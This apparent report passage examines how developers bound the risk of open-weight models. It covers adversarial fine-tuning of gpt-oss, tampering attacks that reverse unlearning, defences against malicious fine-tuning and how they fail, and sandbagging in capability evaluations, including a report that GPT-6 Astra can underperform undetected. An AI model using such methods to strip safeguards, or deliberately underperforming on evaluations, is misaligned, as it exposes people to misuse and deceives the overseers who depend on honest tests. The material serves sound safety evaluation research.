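The team also used five cyber ranges, which are simulated networks where a model has to carry out a series of steps. Every model, including o3, scored 0% without hints. Wallace and colleagues imply that some attempts succeeded with hints, but the model card reports that no model solved any scenario even with them. The two documents cover slightly different versions of gpt-oss, which might explain the difference.

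The zeros are weaker evidence than they look. Kaur's positive control would require a model known to be capable of such attacks, and no model succeeded here. The researchers expected that a human professional could solve all five ranges, but they did not have one try. The zeros may well reflect a real lack of skill, but they cannot show how close any model came to having that skill.

The condition without hints also represents a model working by itself. An attacker who knows something about hacking can tell the model what to try next, much as a hint does, so the score with hints is more relevant for that attacker.

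Wallace and colleagues looked at why the training helped so little. The original model had not refused the cyber tasks, so removing refusals changed nothing. The fine-tuned model did not try to use its browser in 74% of cases, and browsing helped it make progress in only 4%. Most failures came from general weaknesses in managing time, using tools and persisting with promising approaches. Training on examples of successful solutions and having the model choose among several possible next steps each added no more than four points.

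Those results are good evidence that the methods they tried would not help much, but weaker evidence about a very different scaffold. A scaffold can make up for these weaknesses by keeping track of time, handling the tools and sending the model back to an idea it has dropped. Naptime had done something similar for GPT-4 Turbo.

### The estimate of 367 attempts

An attacker can also simply try again. Wallace and colleagues estimated how many attempts per challenge the model would need to solve 75% of the professional set. They fitted the formula

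share solved after k attempts = 1 − (1 − p)^(k^α)

to their results, where p is the chance of success on one attempt and α describes how quickly repeated attempts become less useful. If α is 1, the attempts are independent. If it is 0.5, then 100 attempts are worth only 10 independent ones, since the model tends to repeat its mistakes. The fitted curve reached 75% at 367 attempts.

The researchers call this a naive estimate. The formula assumes that the model has the same chance of solving every challenge and would eventually solve all of them. If more than a quarter of the challenges are beyond it, no number of attempts will bring the score to 75%. But a better scaffold could raise p and sharply reduce the number of attempts needed.

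Whether 367 attempts are realistic depends on the attacker. Wallace and colleagues think a well-resourced group may be able to make that many when searching open-source code for flaws on its own computers. An intruder in a live network would probably set off an alarm long before the 367th. But the attacker Wallace and colleagues declared has a seven-figure budget, and 367 attempts would cost only $3,670 even at $10 each, the average AISI paid for runs of up to 50 million tokens. If the estimate is right, that attacker could score 75% on these challenges when working in private, so a bound for that attacker has to allow for that score.

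### Gaps within the declared scope

The study includes a list of ways in which it may have underestimated what gpt-oss could do:

- The training sets were small and left out important skills. They included many cryptography challenges, for example, but no real, previously unknown software flaws.
- The scaffolds were simple. The team did not build systems that divide work among several agents, equip the model with more specialised software, or combine it with other language models.
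- The team added no pre-training. OpenAI had filtered hazardous material out of the original training data, and an attacker might put such material back.

A person with the declared skills and budget could attempt all of these, so they are untried attacks within the declared scope. The coverage assumption needs a margin large enough to allow for them. Wallace and colleagues present their result as an estimate and do not propose such a margin.

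A comparison of two OpenAI models provides some evidence about the last gap. OpenAI had cut several biology datasets in gpt-oss's pre-training by about half, but had not done so for o4-mini, a closed model with similar general ability. After the same anti-refusal training, the two models did about equally well in biology. Extra pre-training on ordinary biology may therefore bring no quick gains. The comparison is weaker evidence about the hazardous documents that OpenAI filtered out, because halving a dataset differs from removing particular facts.

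Outside experts also checked the stand-in. According to OpenAI, reviewers from SecureBio and the AI evaluation organisation METR, along with the researcher Daniel Kang, saw an early draft and unpublished details of the method and made 22 recommendations. OpenAI acted on 11, including 9 of the 12 that the reviewers considered most urgent. Among other changes, it added training data on protocol errors and a new test whose protocols were not available online. OpenAI declined an urgent recommendation to run all the evaluations with a stronger scaffold, which picks the best of several attempts. It had tried this in part and expected little further gain.

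OpenAI's internal safety group concluded that gpt-oss-120b did not reach the High threshold in either field, even after fine-tuning with the company's best methods. OpenAI also warns in the model card that the cyber challenge results are probably lower bounds, because better elicitation could raise them substantially. Both statements can be true if the model is so far below the threshold that better elicitation would not bring it to High. The evidence that it is that far below is fairly strong for novices and small groups, who would struggle to match OpenAI's training. It is weaker for the well-funded attacker in the declaration, who could build the scaffolds and datasets that the team did not.

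### Absolute and marginal risk

OpenAI also asked whether gpt-oss would give attackers much that they did not already have. This question is about marginal risk, whereas absolute risk is the total danger from what people can do with a model. A model could have high absolute risk but almost no marginal risk if an equally dangerous one is already public. The first capable open-weight model could instead add a good deal to what attackers have while remaining well below the danger threshold.

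On most of the biology tests, at least one existing open-weight model scored about as well as gpt-oss. Wallace and colleagues concluded that the release might add a little to biological capabilities but would not advance them significantly. They had not fine-tuned the other models, which also had no browser in OpenAI's own tests. The comparison therefore overstated gpt-oss's advantage, which is a cautious error for a claim about marginal risk.

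Matching an open-weight rival is better evidence about marginal risk than matching o3, because anyone can download and modify the rival, while OpenAI controls access to o3 and can block people who misuse it. The comparison with o3 was mainly for judging absolute risk.

The marginal risk of releasing a model can change as other models are released. At first, OpenAI compared gpt-oss mainly with DeepSeek R1-0528, and SecureBio found that the fine-tuned gpt-oss generally did better. During the testing, other companies released Qwen 3 Thinking and Kimi K2, which were competitive with the fine-tuned gpt-oss in biology. The expected marginal risk of releasing gpt-oss therefore fell within weeks.

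A series of releases can be dangerous even if each adds little. Suppose the best open-weight model scores 20% on a test with a danger threshold of 40%, and each new release beats the best existing one by 3 points. Every developer could truthfully call its contribution small, but the seventh release would score 41%. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that increments like these can add up to a substantial increase in total risk. Wallace and colleagues want developers to consider absolute risk alongside marginal risk. Tse and colleagues recommend regularly reviewing whether the cumulative trend has changed the appropriate threshold for release.

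Newer models have since overtaken all the models in OpenAI's comparison. In figures Amazon (2026) published on December 1, the open-weight Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 77.9% on the coding benchmark DeepSWE, ahead of the closed models Claude Opus 5.5 (71.3%) and GPT-6 Astra (71.2%). On a benchmark of scientific work at the command line, however, Kimi scored 35.7% and GPT-6 Astra 67.9%. Neither benchmark tests dangerous capabilities, but The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that the safety non-profit SaferAI found the open-weight model GLM-5.2 only a few months behind GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 on cyber and biology tasks. GLM-5.2 refused none of the offensive-cyber or dual-use biology tasks it received.

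As a result, gpt-oss probably adds less to an attacker's options now than it did in 2025. But a developer planning a new release can't reuse the old comparison, because almost any strong new model would look like a large advance over the models of 2025. The same model might look like a small advance over those of late 2026, even if its absolute risk is much higher than that of gpt-oss.

Thinking Machines' *A Safe Path to Open Weights* describes a later use of OpenAI's approach. Thinking Machines adversarially fine-tuned versions of its Inkling models, and outside organisations tested the models for dangerous capabilities. They found none that would meaningfully increase real-world risk beyond what existing open-weight models already allowed. This finding is about marginal risk, so its meaning depends on how dangerous those existing models were.

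### Fine-tuning as a stand-in for unknown prompts

Wallace and colleagues used fine-tuning to represent people who would fine-tune the model. If changing a model's weights is a more powerful attack than changing its prompt, fine-tuning could also give a cautious estimate of what people could do with prompts nobody has thought of yet. Che, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this idea in *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*. They compare it with safety engineering, where a building has to withstand several times the load its designers expect.

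They began with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, an open model with 8 billion weights, and applied eight methods of unlearning, which is further training meant to remove particular knowledge. Here, that knowledge was biology that could be useful for both research and weapons. They saved eight versions from each method and added one model that other researchers had published, for a total of 65.

They then tried to recover the knowledge with 11 attacks. Five changed only the input, for example by searching automatically for a string of text that raised the score. Of the other six, two altered the model's activations (the numbers it computes while processing text) and four altered its weights. Guessing on the multiple-choice test would score about 25%. The table shows the results for the original model and for the best version from four of the unlearning methods.

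| Model | No attack | Best input attack | Best tampering attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original, without unlearning | 70% | 75% | 71% |
| Random misdirection (RMU) | 26% | 34% | 57% |
| Erasure of language memory (ELM) | 24% | 38% | 71% |
| Representation rerouting (RR) | 26% | 28% | 66% |
| Tamper attack resistance (TAR) | 28% | 29% | 36% |

An evaluator who tried only the five input attacks on the RR model would have seen a score of 28%, barely better than guessing, and might have concluded that the knowledge was gone. Tampering brought the score back to 66%, close to the original 70%. The TAR model resisted tampering much better, but it lost most of its general usefulness, and its conversation score fell from 78 out of 100 to 12.

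Che and colleagues report that fine-tuning could reliably reverse the best unlearning methods within 16 training steps. They also list runs of 25 and 50 steps, so the 16-step figure does not describe every experiment. But a single step raised the score by more than 25 points for six of the eight methods. Most of the knowledge must still have been in the weights, because one step on 64 examples could hardly have taught it from scratch. Real attackers are not limited to 16 steps either, and *A Few Steps Further* (2026) deals with defences that fail under longer training.

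### 64 of 65 and 60 of 65

The most important comparison is between fine-tuning attacks and input attacks. Two kinds of fine-tuning attack were meant to restore the biology knowledge, one by adjusting all the weights and the other by training a small set of added ones. For each model, Che and colleagues compared the better of these two with the best of the five input attacks. Fine-tuning did at least as well on 64 of the 65 models.

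A stricter test used an attack from AISI. The AISI researchers knew how it worked but the colleagues who built the defences did not, so it was a fair substitute for a prompt attack that a developer has not anticipated. Fine-tuning matched or beat it on 60 of the 65 models, so an evaluator who had never seen the attack could have used the fine-tuning score as an upper bound on the attack's score and been right about 92% of the time.

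The pattern also has a plausible explanation. Three underlying factors accounted for 89% of the variation in how well the 11 attacks worked across the 65 models, which Che and colleagues take to mean that different attacks exploit related weaknesses. A prompt has to get around whatever is suppressing the knowledge, whereas fine-tuning can change the suppression directly. This makes it more likely that the result would hold for another prompt attack on a similar model.

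A ceiling that fails on 5 models out of 65 is not a guarantee, and the true failure rate could be higher. If the 65 models were independent samples from a larger group, the 95% upper limit on the failure rate would be about 15.5%. But they all came from the same original model, and most came in families of eight successive versions from the same method, so they provide much less information than 65 unrelated models would. The study therefore can't establish how often the ceiling would fail for a much larger model or a different kind of defence.

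The count also leaves out the size of each failure. An ordinary safety margin covers a new prompt attack that beats fine-tuning by one point, but may not cover one that beats it by 30. A developer cannot measure this gap for an attack it has never seen. It can at least run both kinds of attack and use the highest score. That would have dealt with the one exception among the five known input attacks, but not with the five exceptions from AISI's attacks.

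Fine-tuning also did not always beat prompting. In the first row of the table, which covers the original model before unlearning, the best input attack scored 75% and the best tampering attack 71%. Fine-tuning was the stronger attack only when there was suppressed knowledge to restore. The cyber version of gpt-oss was in a similar position, since the original model had not refused the tasks and most of its failures came from poor planning and tool use. In such cases, the score after fine-tuning is a less reliable ceiling for what a better prompt or scaffold could achieve.

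The results also may not carry over from one test to another. When Che and colleagues used a second biology evaluation, from AISI, the success of most tampering attacks on the first test was only weakly related to the results on the second. Tampering could therefore reveal something about new attacks on the same task without revealing much about a new task. A developer that uses fine-tuning as a stand-in still has to show that its proxy tasks represent the real danger.

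Fine-tuning usually gave a high enough estimate of what people could extract from a model, and it took far fewer resources than automated searches for prompts. Tse and colleagues write that simulated tampering provides "tighter upper bounds" on what people could extract, which is too strong as a general description of these results because the estimate was sometimes too low. A developer could reasonably prefer fine-tuning to prompt attacks alone, while treating the score as an estimate that needs a margin.

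For a model whose weights stay secure, the tampering estimate may be much too high. If a company offered the RR model only through a chat window, customers could not fine-tune it. The best of the five prompt attacks reached 28%, while the tampering estimate is 66%. With a danger threshold of 50%, the tampering result would count against release even if no customer could get above 30%. The company could accept that result, or it could test many more prompt attacks to argue for a lower estimate. If it tested more prompts, it would again have to show that no untried prompt does much better, which is the problem the tampering test was meant to solve.

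## What happens when fine-tuning goes beyond the tested budget?

If the company published the RR model's weights instead of offering the model through a chat window, anyone could fine-tune it for more training steps than the company had tested.

A developer must choose its defence before releasing the weights. Anyone who downloads them can study that defence and then choose the data, method and length of training. If the developer tested 1,000 steps of harmful training, an attacker can run 10,000. The developer can't then strengthen the defence in the downloaded copies, because it no longer controls them. This weakens any inability argument that depends on the developer having trained a dangerous ability out of the model, since someone else may be able to train it back in.

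### Refusals, suppressed knowledge and new ability

Fine-tuning can make a model more dangerous in three ways, which papers often conflate. It can remove refusals, so the model gives help it could already give. It can recover knowledge that the developer suppressed but did not remove from the weights. Or it can teach the model something it never knew.

A bound on one of these effects does not bound the others. Even if 5,000 steps of training cannot teach a model advanced virology, 50 steps might be enough to stop it refusing questions about the virology it already knows. In the gpt-oss study, Wallace and colleagues removed nearly all the refusals but barely improved the model's hacking ability, so a single figure for "resistance to fine-tuning" would have been misleading.

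Recovered knowledge is hard to distinguish from new knowledge because both raise the test score. Qi, Wei and colleagues (2024), in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, suggest training the model on material unrelated to the tested subject. If its score on that subject then recovers, the knowledge was probably already in the weights, because the new material could not have supplied it.

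### Four templates behind fifteen defences

*A Few Steps Further* (Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues) reviewed fifteen defences against malicious fine-tuning, twelve of them from 2025 or later. Most are designed to stop the model from learning harmful behaviour. Three are designed to make harmful training ruin the model's general ability, an approach called self-destruction, so that the attacker ends up with a model that complies with harmful requests but is useless.

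The fifteen defences reduce to four templates, each built around a limited picture of the attacker.

| Template | What the developer trains for | Where the protection can end | Defences tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robust basin | The model stays safe after any small change to its weights or internal activity | Larger changes | Vaccine, VAA, SAM-unlearning |
| Information removal | The model's internal activity on harmful requests contains nothing useful | Internal activity that forms during later training | None |
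| Look-ahead | The model still refuses, or stops working, after a short simulated attack | Attacks longer than the simulated one | Booster, CTRAP |
| Coupling trap | Learning harmful answers damages ordinary ability | Training that breaks this link | SDD |

The robust basin shows the limit most clearly. Let θ be the model's weights, L its error on a mixture of harmful requests it should refuse and ordinary ones it should answer, and Δ a set of small changes to the weights. Leaving aside an extra term for general ability, the developer looks for the θ that minimises

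max L(θ + δ), taken over all δ in Δ.

This keeps the error low even after the worst change in Δ. But each step of fine-tuning moves the weights a little further, and after enough steps the total change may lie outside Δ, where the developer did nothing to keep the error low. Similarly, a developer who simulates an attack of ten steps has no particular reason to expect protection at step 1,000. Both defences have a limited scope, even if the developer never states it.

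### Results of 72 longer runs

Zloczower and colleagues tested six of the defences on four open-weight models with 7 or 8 billion weights. They trained each defended model on 9,000 harmful questions and answers, going through the whole set three times. They repeated this at three learning rates, which control how far each step moves the weights, for a total of 72 runs of 3,375 steps each. They also attacked the undefended models the same way.

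The researchers measured harmfulness at 21 points in each run on the StrongREJECT scale. A separate AI model scores replies to harmful requests from 0 to 1 by how useful they would be to the person asking. The researchers measured general capability with 600 multiple-choice questions.

All 72 runs ended with a more harmful model than they began with. Harmfulness rose by 0.372 on average, and by between 0.022 and 0.520 in individual runs. On Llama-3.1-8B at the highest learning rate, the six defended models finished between 0.515 and 0.527. The undefended model finished at 0.528, so by then the defences made almost no difference.

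The outcome varied a good deal between models and defences, as four runs at the highest learning rate show:

| Defence and model | Harmfulness | General capability |
|---|---|---|
| Vaccine on Llama-2 | Rose from 0.013 to 0.393 | Rose from 0.451 to 0.537 |
| CTRAP on Zephyr | Rose from 0.028 to 0.521 | Fell from 0.574 to 0.501 |
| VAA on Qwen3 | Peaked at 0.363, ended at 0.241 | Fell from 0.455 to 0.255 |
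| VAA on Zephyr | Never above 0.069 | Fell from 0.425 to 0.378 |

With Vaccine on Llama-2, the attacker got a model that was more harmful and more capable. With VAA on Qwen3, the attack succeeded only in part, and the final capability score was about what random guessing would give on four-option questions. VAA on Zephyr resisted the attack at all three learning rates, but the defended model started with a capability score of 0.425, compared with 0.664 for the undefended Zephyr. Zloczower and colleagues also point out that three passes through the data is a limited budget, so they cannot tell whether VAA would withstand a longer attack.

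The comparison with the undefended models is more informative than the count of 72 out of 72, because that count includes a run where harmfulness rose by only 0.022. Each run used one random seed, and all runs used the same harmful data. But the researchers did not tailor the attack to any of the defences, so a skilled attacker might do better. The study also doesn't show how little training would be enough, because its early measurements come from a schedule designed for the full run, which starts slowly. An attacker with a smaller budget would plan the training differently.

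These results are mainly about refusals. A higher StrongREJECT score means the replies look more useful to someone with a harmful request, but it doesn't show that the model has learned anything dangerous.

### A weak attack and a strong one

*TamperBench* (Hossain et al., 2026) looked for the worst result an attacker could get from each of 21 open-weight models. It tried nine kinds of tampering on each model, with 40 combinations of settings for each kind, and counted an attack only if the model kept at least 90% of its original score on a test of general knowledge and reasoning. Every model still reached a harmfulness score above 0.74.

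The 90% condition was needed because a damaged model can look dangerous. Without it, the full fine-tuning that made Qwen3-8B appear most harmful also cut its general test score from 59% to 18%. A model this damaged might agree to every request without giving much useful help.

The defences' results also depended on the strength of the attack. In the weak attack, training lasted at most 64 steps and 2% of the data was harmful. This raised the harmfulness of the undefended Qwen3-8B to 0.56. With a well-tuned version of the Booster defence, it reached 0.07. Under a full-strength attack, all the defended models in this comparison reached at least 0.82. A developer who published only the weak-attack result could truthfully report that Booster had cut harmfulness by seven-eighths, but a reader who did not know about the 64-step limit would wrongly conclude that the defence also worked against stronger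 attacks.

### Two claims that failed within their stated scope

Longer training exceeds the tested budget, but a defence can also fail within that budget. Qi and colleagues re-examined two defences, RepNoise and TAR, using only attacks allowed by the threat models that the defences' developers had set.

RepNoise pushes the model's internal activity on harmful questions towards random noise. Its developers reported that the model still refused over 90% of harmful questions after training on up to 10,000 harmful examples. TAR first suppresses dangerous knowledge and then trains the model against simulated attacks. *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2024) presented TAR as the first method to prove robust under its developers' own red-teaming, which covered 28 attacks and up to 5,000 training steps.

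Qi and colleagues first repeated the original attacks with different random seeds, which change, among other things, the order in which the model sees its training data. RepNoise's original test had used a fixed order. Over five new orders, the most harmful result at two of the learning rates almost matched that of the undefended model. TAR's developers had reported that two attacks failed completely and a third brought the biology score back to about 45%. In the best of five runs, all three attacks raised the score above 60%, close to what it was before the defence.

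An attacker can keep the best training run and discard the others, so a declared scope should include the number of runs as well as the number of attempts at a task.

Changing the training software also made the attacks more reliable, as did starting the training more gently. TAR had been causing very large weight changes in the first few steps, which probably damaged the model before it could relearn anything. Qi and colleagues noticed this and designed a run that avoided it. Che and colleagues' best tampering attack had raised a TAR model to only 36%, so even a team looking for failures can miss a better attack.

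Training on harmless data also weakened both defences. After training on 100 harmless examples, the RepNoise model again answered many harmful questions. The TAR model recovered much of its biology score after training on material its developers had chosen because it lacked the suppressed knowledge. By Qi and colleagues' test, neither defence had removed the knowledge. Che and colleagues similarly found that 16 steps of fine-tuning could reverse the best unlearning methods.

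TAR's developers had also averaged the results of their 28 attacks. Twenty used the same dataset with different settings, and only two trained a small set of added weights instead of the whole model. Those two attacks got past the defence, as the developers reported, but hardly affected the average.

### An excluded attack in *Gradient Immunity*

Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Immunity*, make a narrower claim. During training, an error signal called the gradient travels back through the model and determines how each weight changes. Their defence adds a component that blocks this signal whenever it recognises an example as harmful, so the example barely changes the weights.

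The defence was tested on two models with three datasets each. In all six cases, harmful requests succeeded exactly as often after the malicious fine-tuning as before it. Without the defence, the fine-tuning raised the success rate from 1% to 74% in one of these cases.

The assumed attacker has one chip with 80 gigabytes of memory and about 100 harmful examples. The threat model excludes anyone who deletes, bypasses, replaces or retrains the protective component. It also assumes the defenders already hold examples that cover the attacker's. For two of the datasets, the attacker used the same 100 examples that the defenders had used to build the component, and the defenders had set the blocking threshold to catch every one. The design therefore comes close to guaranteeing the unchanged success rates. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that harmful examples outside this coverage can break the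 defence if the resulting changes are large enough.

Excluding attacks on the component matters even more. A second part of the defence cancels the component's effect on the model's answers, so removing both parts would leave the answers unchanged and the model unprotected. Huang and colleagues suggest that a provider could make removal difficult by merging the component with neighbouring calculations, but they discuss this only in theory. Their experiments are good evidence about a provider that keeps control of the component, but little evidence about an ordinary open-weight release, where the attacker can edit everything.

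The defence also hinders legitimate users. On the hardest dataset, it blocked 21% of the safe training examples for one model and 31% for the other. The paper reports these rates, and its threat model shows which releases the claim covers.

### Keeping the knowledge out of pre-training

The best evidence that a defence can withstand substantial training comes from models that never learned the dangerous material. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2026) trained several models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch on 550 billion tokens of text. For some models, they first removed documents that might contain knowledge relevant to biological weapons. Their stronger filter removed every document containing at least two terms from a list of suspect words, about 8% of the pre-training documents. They saw no loss of unrelated abilities.

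They then trained the filtered models on biology text for up to 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens. The models resisted substantially throughout, more than ten times as much as models with existing defences added after pre-training. Training on unrelated text left the filtered models' biology scores unchanged but quickly undid the added defences. Qi and colleagues' test therefore suggests that the filtered models really lacked the knowledge, and that an attacker would have to teach it to them.

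O'Brien and colleagues say that 10,000 steps is not a very large amount of fine-tuning. Someone who can run 100 steps almost certainly has the equipment and skill to run thousands more at little extra cost. Good training data may be a bigger obstacle. O'Brien and colleagues used biology documents from a project that spent over $200,000 on its datasets and tests, and truly dangerous material would probably be harder to assemble.

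A filtered model can still use information supplied to it. The filtered models did well when a question came with a passage that contained the answer. O'Brien and colleagues could prevent this by adding another defence, which disrupts the model's internal activity on the forbidden subject. But none of their defences withstood an attack that combined fine-tuning with a supplied passage.

They also suspect that filtering works for precise knowledge but not for tendencies such as producing toxic text or complying with harmful requests. If so, a developer could use filtering to support a bound on what a model knows, but would need separate evidence that the model refuses harmful requests. The experiments covered only small models, biology and short questions, so a developer cannot assume the same resistance to fine-tuning in a much larger model.

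### Why the number of steps is not enough

A later test produced a much lower figure for the same kind of model. Rosati, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety*, trained one of the strongly filtered models at several learning rates. At the highest rate, the model's score on a biology test passed 60% after about 126 steps. At a third of that rate, it reached only 48% after 510 steps.

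This does not directly refute the 10,000-step result. The filtered model started at 41% on Rosati and colleagues' test, well above the 25% expected from guessing, and O'Brien and colleagues had used revised versions of that test. Some of the improvement might also come from learning to answer multiple-choice questions rather than learning biology. Filtering still did better than the other defences at the highest rate, where a TAR model passed 60% after about 66 steps. But anyone planning to rely on the 10,000-step figure should first find out why the two results differ so much.

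The TAR results depend heavily on the learning rate. At the lowest rate, the TAR model was still at 31% after 510 steps. At ten times that rate, it passed 60% after about 66 steps. A claim that the model "resists 500 steps" would therefore hold only at some learning rates, and the attacker chooses which rate to use.

### A proof about slowing harmful training

Rosati and colleagues also worked out a theory of defences that try to make training slow. The speed of training depends on how sharply the model's error curves as the weights change. Where it curves sharply, a large step overshoots, so training has to proceed in small ones. In a simplified case, the best standard method is guaranteed to bring the error within ε of its minimum in about

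k = √(2LD²/ε)

steps, where D is the distance from the starting weights to the best ones and L measures the curvature. If the developer makes L 100 times larger, the number of steps rises tenfold.

The paper's own defence, SpecDef, increases the curvature without changing the model's answers. It raises how much a few of the model's tables of weights stretch the numbers passing through them, and adds layers that cancel the extra stretching. In tests on a Llama model that had unlearned biology, strong enough stretching made training break down at every learning rate tested.

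They then proved that an attacker who understands the method can undo it. If the largest stretching factor is M, the attacker can reduce it to M^(1/k) by making the model about k times as large. For M = 10,000, doubling the model's size reduces the factor to 100, and quadrupling it reduces the factor to 10. If the developer makes the stretching 10,000 times stronger, raising M to 100 million, the attacker can still get back to 10 with a model eight times the original size, only twice as large as the one needed before.

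This limit applies to a broad class of methods that work by slowing training, so Rosati and colleagues conclude that protection against determined attackers will need some other principle. Filtering may be one candidate, since it changes what the model has learned and not just how fast it learns. Slowing training may still keep people who fine-tune a model for ordinary purposes from accidentally weakening its safeguards, which Rosati and colleagues treat as a separate goal from security against attackers. They also do not consider anyone who can afford to train a similar model from scratch.

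### What a claim about cost can support

Qi and colleagues compare a claim with clear limits to the rating of a safe. A TL-15 rating certifies that a safe can withstand an expert with a limited set of common burglary tools for 15 minutes, but not that it will never open. A shop owner can plan around those 15 minutes, for instance by having a guard check the safe every ten minutes.

A developer could make the same kind of claim about a model: "After at most 10,000 steps on the listed types of data, at any learning rate and in the best of ten runs, the model scores no more than 40%." The developer can use this conditional bound to decide whether to release the model to people who could not exceed that budget. The coverage assumption behind the bound must also hold for datasets and learning rates that nobody tried.

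No finite test can support the claim that a model cannot relearn a capability, because that claim would have to hold for every fine-tuning budget. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) argue in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* that enough fine-tuning on enough data can undo the safeguards of any model. They think a defence can at most make harmful fine-tuning sufficiently burdensome.

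Whether the extra fine-tuning is burdensome enough depends on how much money, time and skill it takes, which the number of steps does not measure. Casper and colleagues point out that thousands of steps may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars. The attacker in the Tern example has $1,000 and could afford that many times over. If this attacker instead had to spend $200,000 creating a dataset, they could not afford the attack, at least until someone published a suitable dataset.

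Developers should also be cautious about their own figures. According to Casper and colleagues, papers on new defences often report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of harmful examples, but outside red teams have found that the best defences withstand only several hundred fine-tuning steps. Examples and steps are different units, but the pattern is a good reason to ask an outside team to attack the defence before release and to leave a wide margin.

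People have already fine-tuned thousands of open-weight text models to disable their safeguards. If one attacker shares the resulting model, others can use it without paying for the fine-tuning themselves. A developer that relies on an attack costing $200,000 is therefore assuming either that nobody with that much money will attack the model or that whoever does will keep the result private.

Some attackers can avoid the cost of fine-tuning. *Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning* argues that people who run a model on their own computers may not need to change its weights, because they can manipulate its prompts or internal activity much more cheaply. A developer therefore has to base its claim on the cheapest route to the harm. If fine-tuning a filtered model to do a dangerous biology task costs $200,000, but the model can do the same task with a $50 textbook in its prompt, the attacker only has to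 spend $50.

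## What if the model does not show its full ability?

Every route to harm described so far begins with a person trying to get more out of a model. But a model can also score low on a test because it did less than it could. In one line of the threat model for Tern 1.0, the developer assumed that Tern had performed at its best and promised separate evidence for this. The 28% limit depends on that assumption. If Tern solved 18 tasks but could have solved 60, we couldn't tell from the score.

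### What people can draw out, and what the model can do

When the threat is human misuse, testers need to elicit only as much ability from the model as attackers could, so a strong red team can stand in for the attackers. This is not enough if the model itself may act harmfully, because it could use abilities that no person has elicited. It could fail a task in the test and then perform it after release. Testers therefore have to set an upper limit on what the model could do in any situation it may meet in deployment, including after it recognises that the test is over.

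The assumption about effort matters for misuse too. Comparing a red team with criminals makes sense only if the model responds to both the same way. If it underperforms whenever a request looks like a test, an unskilled criminal could get more from it than 100 experts did.

*Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (Greenblatt, Roger et al., 2024) distinguishes an ability a model exhibits from one it possesses. A model possesses an ability if some reasonable prompt would bring it out. Asking the model to translate like a professional is reasonable, but pasting a French–English dictionary into the prompt is not, because the dictionary supplies the ability. An ability the model possesses is hidden from a tester who doesn't know any prompt that brings it out.

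### Ordinary and deliberate causes

Deliberate underperformance, or sandbagging, gets most of the attention, but Redwood Research also worries about more ordinary causes. A model trained on human writing may imitate how a person would do a task even when another method would work better. On one set of research tasks, AI agents checked their scores about eight times as often as human experts did, so an agent that copied the humans might well have done worse. A model may also remain averse to harmful tasks after its developer has trained it to be helpful-only.

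Developers can accidentally cause a model to show less than its full ability. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black et al., 2025) warns that shallow unlearning may hide a dangerous ability without removing it. Training a model not to refuse may lead it to give poor answers instead.

Redwood Research's *Misalignment and Strategic Underperformance* distinguishes hiding an ability from failing to learn one. A model that has avoided learning a skill cannot use it against anyone, though someone with the weights might still teach the model that skill. Dangerous-capability evaluations are mainly about abilities the model already has.

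### Four claims behind a low score

Suppose an evaluator fine-tunes a model on some dangerous tasks and then tests it on others. Redwood Research sets out what the developer must defend before treating a low test score as an upper limit:

1. The developer has listed the plausible causes of underperformance.
2. A model that underperforms on the test tasks would also underperform on the training tasks, so training would expose the problem.
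3. The training signal penalises underperformance.
4. Training then removes the underperformance, including on the test tasks.

A developer who is 90% confident in each claim, given the ones before it, should be 66% confident in all four (0.9^4 ≈ 0.66). Even if a claim fails, the score may still be accurate, since the model may have been doing its best.

Nobody can prove that the list of causes is complete. Missing a cause is less serious than missing a route to harm in the threat model, because training may remove a cause that nobody thought of, as long as that cause also affects the training tasks.

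Fine-tuning a model for every dangerous task is expensive, so developers often just prompt a helpful-only model instead. This addresses causes of underperformance that affect many tasks. For example, if helpful-only training includes some dangerous tasks, a general aversion to harm will probably appear in those tasks and training will remove it. But underperformance confined to a few important tasks could remain.

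A developer could also argue that the model is not sandbagging. A Redwood Research post suggests three kinds of evidence: the model cannot work out how to sandbag, its scores fit the trend from earlier models, and it does worse on hard problems than on easy ones, as expected. When the post was published, its author thought models could not yet sandbag on selected tasks.

A developer can no longer rely on the model being too weak to sandbag. OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model can underperform in evaluations without being detected when testers push it to evade monitoring. OpenAI's system card, as quoted by the news site Transformer, says of covert sandbagging that "we would likely be unable to catch it". This is evidence about what Astra can do, and does not show that it sandbags unprompted.

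### Ten tasks, five for training

In an example from Redwood Research, a developer collects ten dangerous tasks, trains the model on five chosen at random and tests it on the other five. The model does badly on one of the test tasks. The developer cannot conclude that the model lacks the ability, because it may be holding back on that task alone.

If the model holds back on exactly one of the ten tasks, there is a 50% chance that a random split puts that task in the test half, which is not used for training. If it holds back on two, the chance that both land there is 22%, and for three it is 8%. Even when training exposes one hidden ability, it may not restore another. A random split would be more reassuring with a very large collection of tasks, but dangerous tasks are hard to build. Redwood Research therefore advises developers to ask directly whether the model might hold back in training,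 rather than rely on the random split.

A developer could instead include all ten kinds of task in training and keep separate problems of each kind for the test. The training might then teach the model a task it could not do before, so the test would overestimate its original ability. This error is on the cautious side for an upper limit, though it could make a harmless model look dangerous.

The model may also behave differently on the training examples because someone else wrote them. If it can recognise its own writing, it could learn to imitate the examples well and still hold back when it writes an answer from scratch. One remedy is to insert human-written passages at irregular points in the model's own answers, so that it cannot easily predict whether the next passage will be its own or a human's.

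### How good must the examples and graders be?

Training on correct solutions can reveal a model's ability only up to a certain level. Redwood Research argues that enough examples of the right kind should raise the model's performance at least to the quality of the examples or the best quality it can imitate, whichever is lower.

Suppose the danger threshold is 40% and the examples come from experts who solve 90% of the tasks. If the model solves only 30% after training, the quality of the examples did not limit its score, so m is probably below the threshold. If the examples instead come from people who solve 30% of the tasks, the same score is almost no evidence about whether the model could do better. Redwood Research makes the same point with chess. A model that still plays worse than a grandmaster after training on grandmasters' moves was probably worse before training too, but a model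 that now equals them may have been superhuman all along.

Even with excellent human examples, m can understate the model's ability, because it measures how well the model can imitate people. A model might fail to copy a human hacker's method but still succeed by dividing the problem in a way that no person would.

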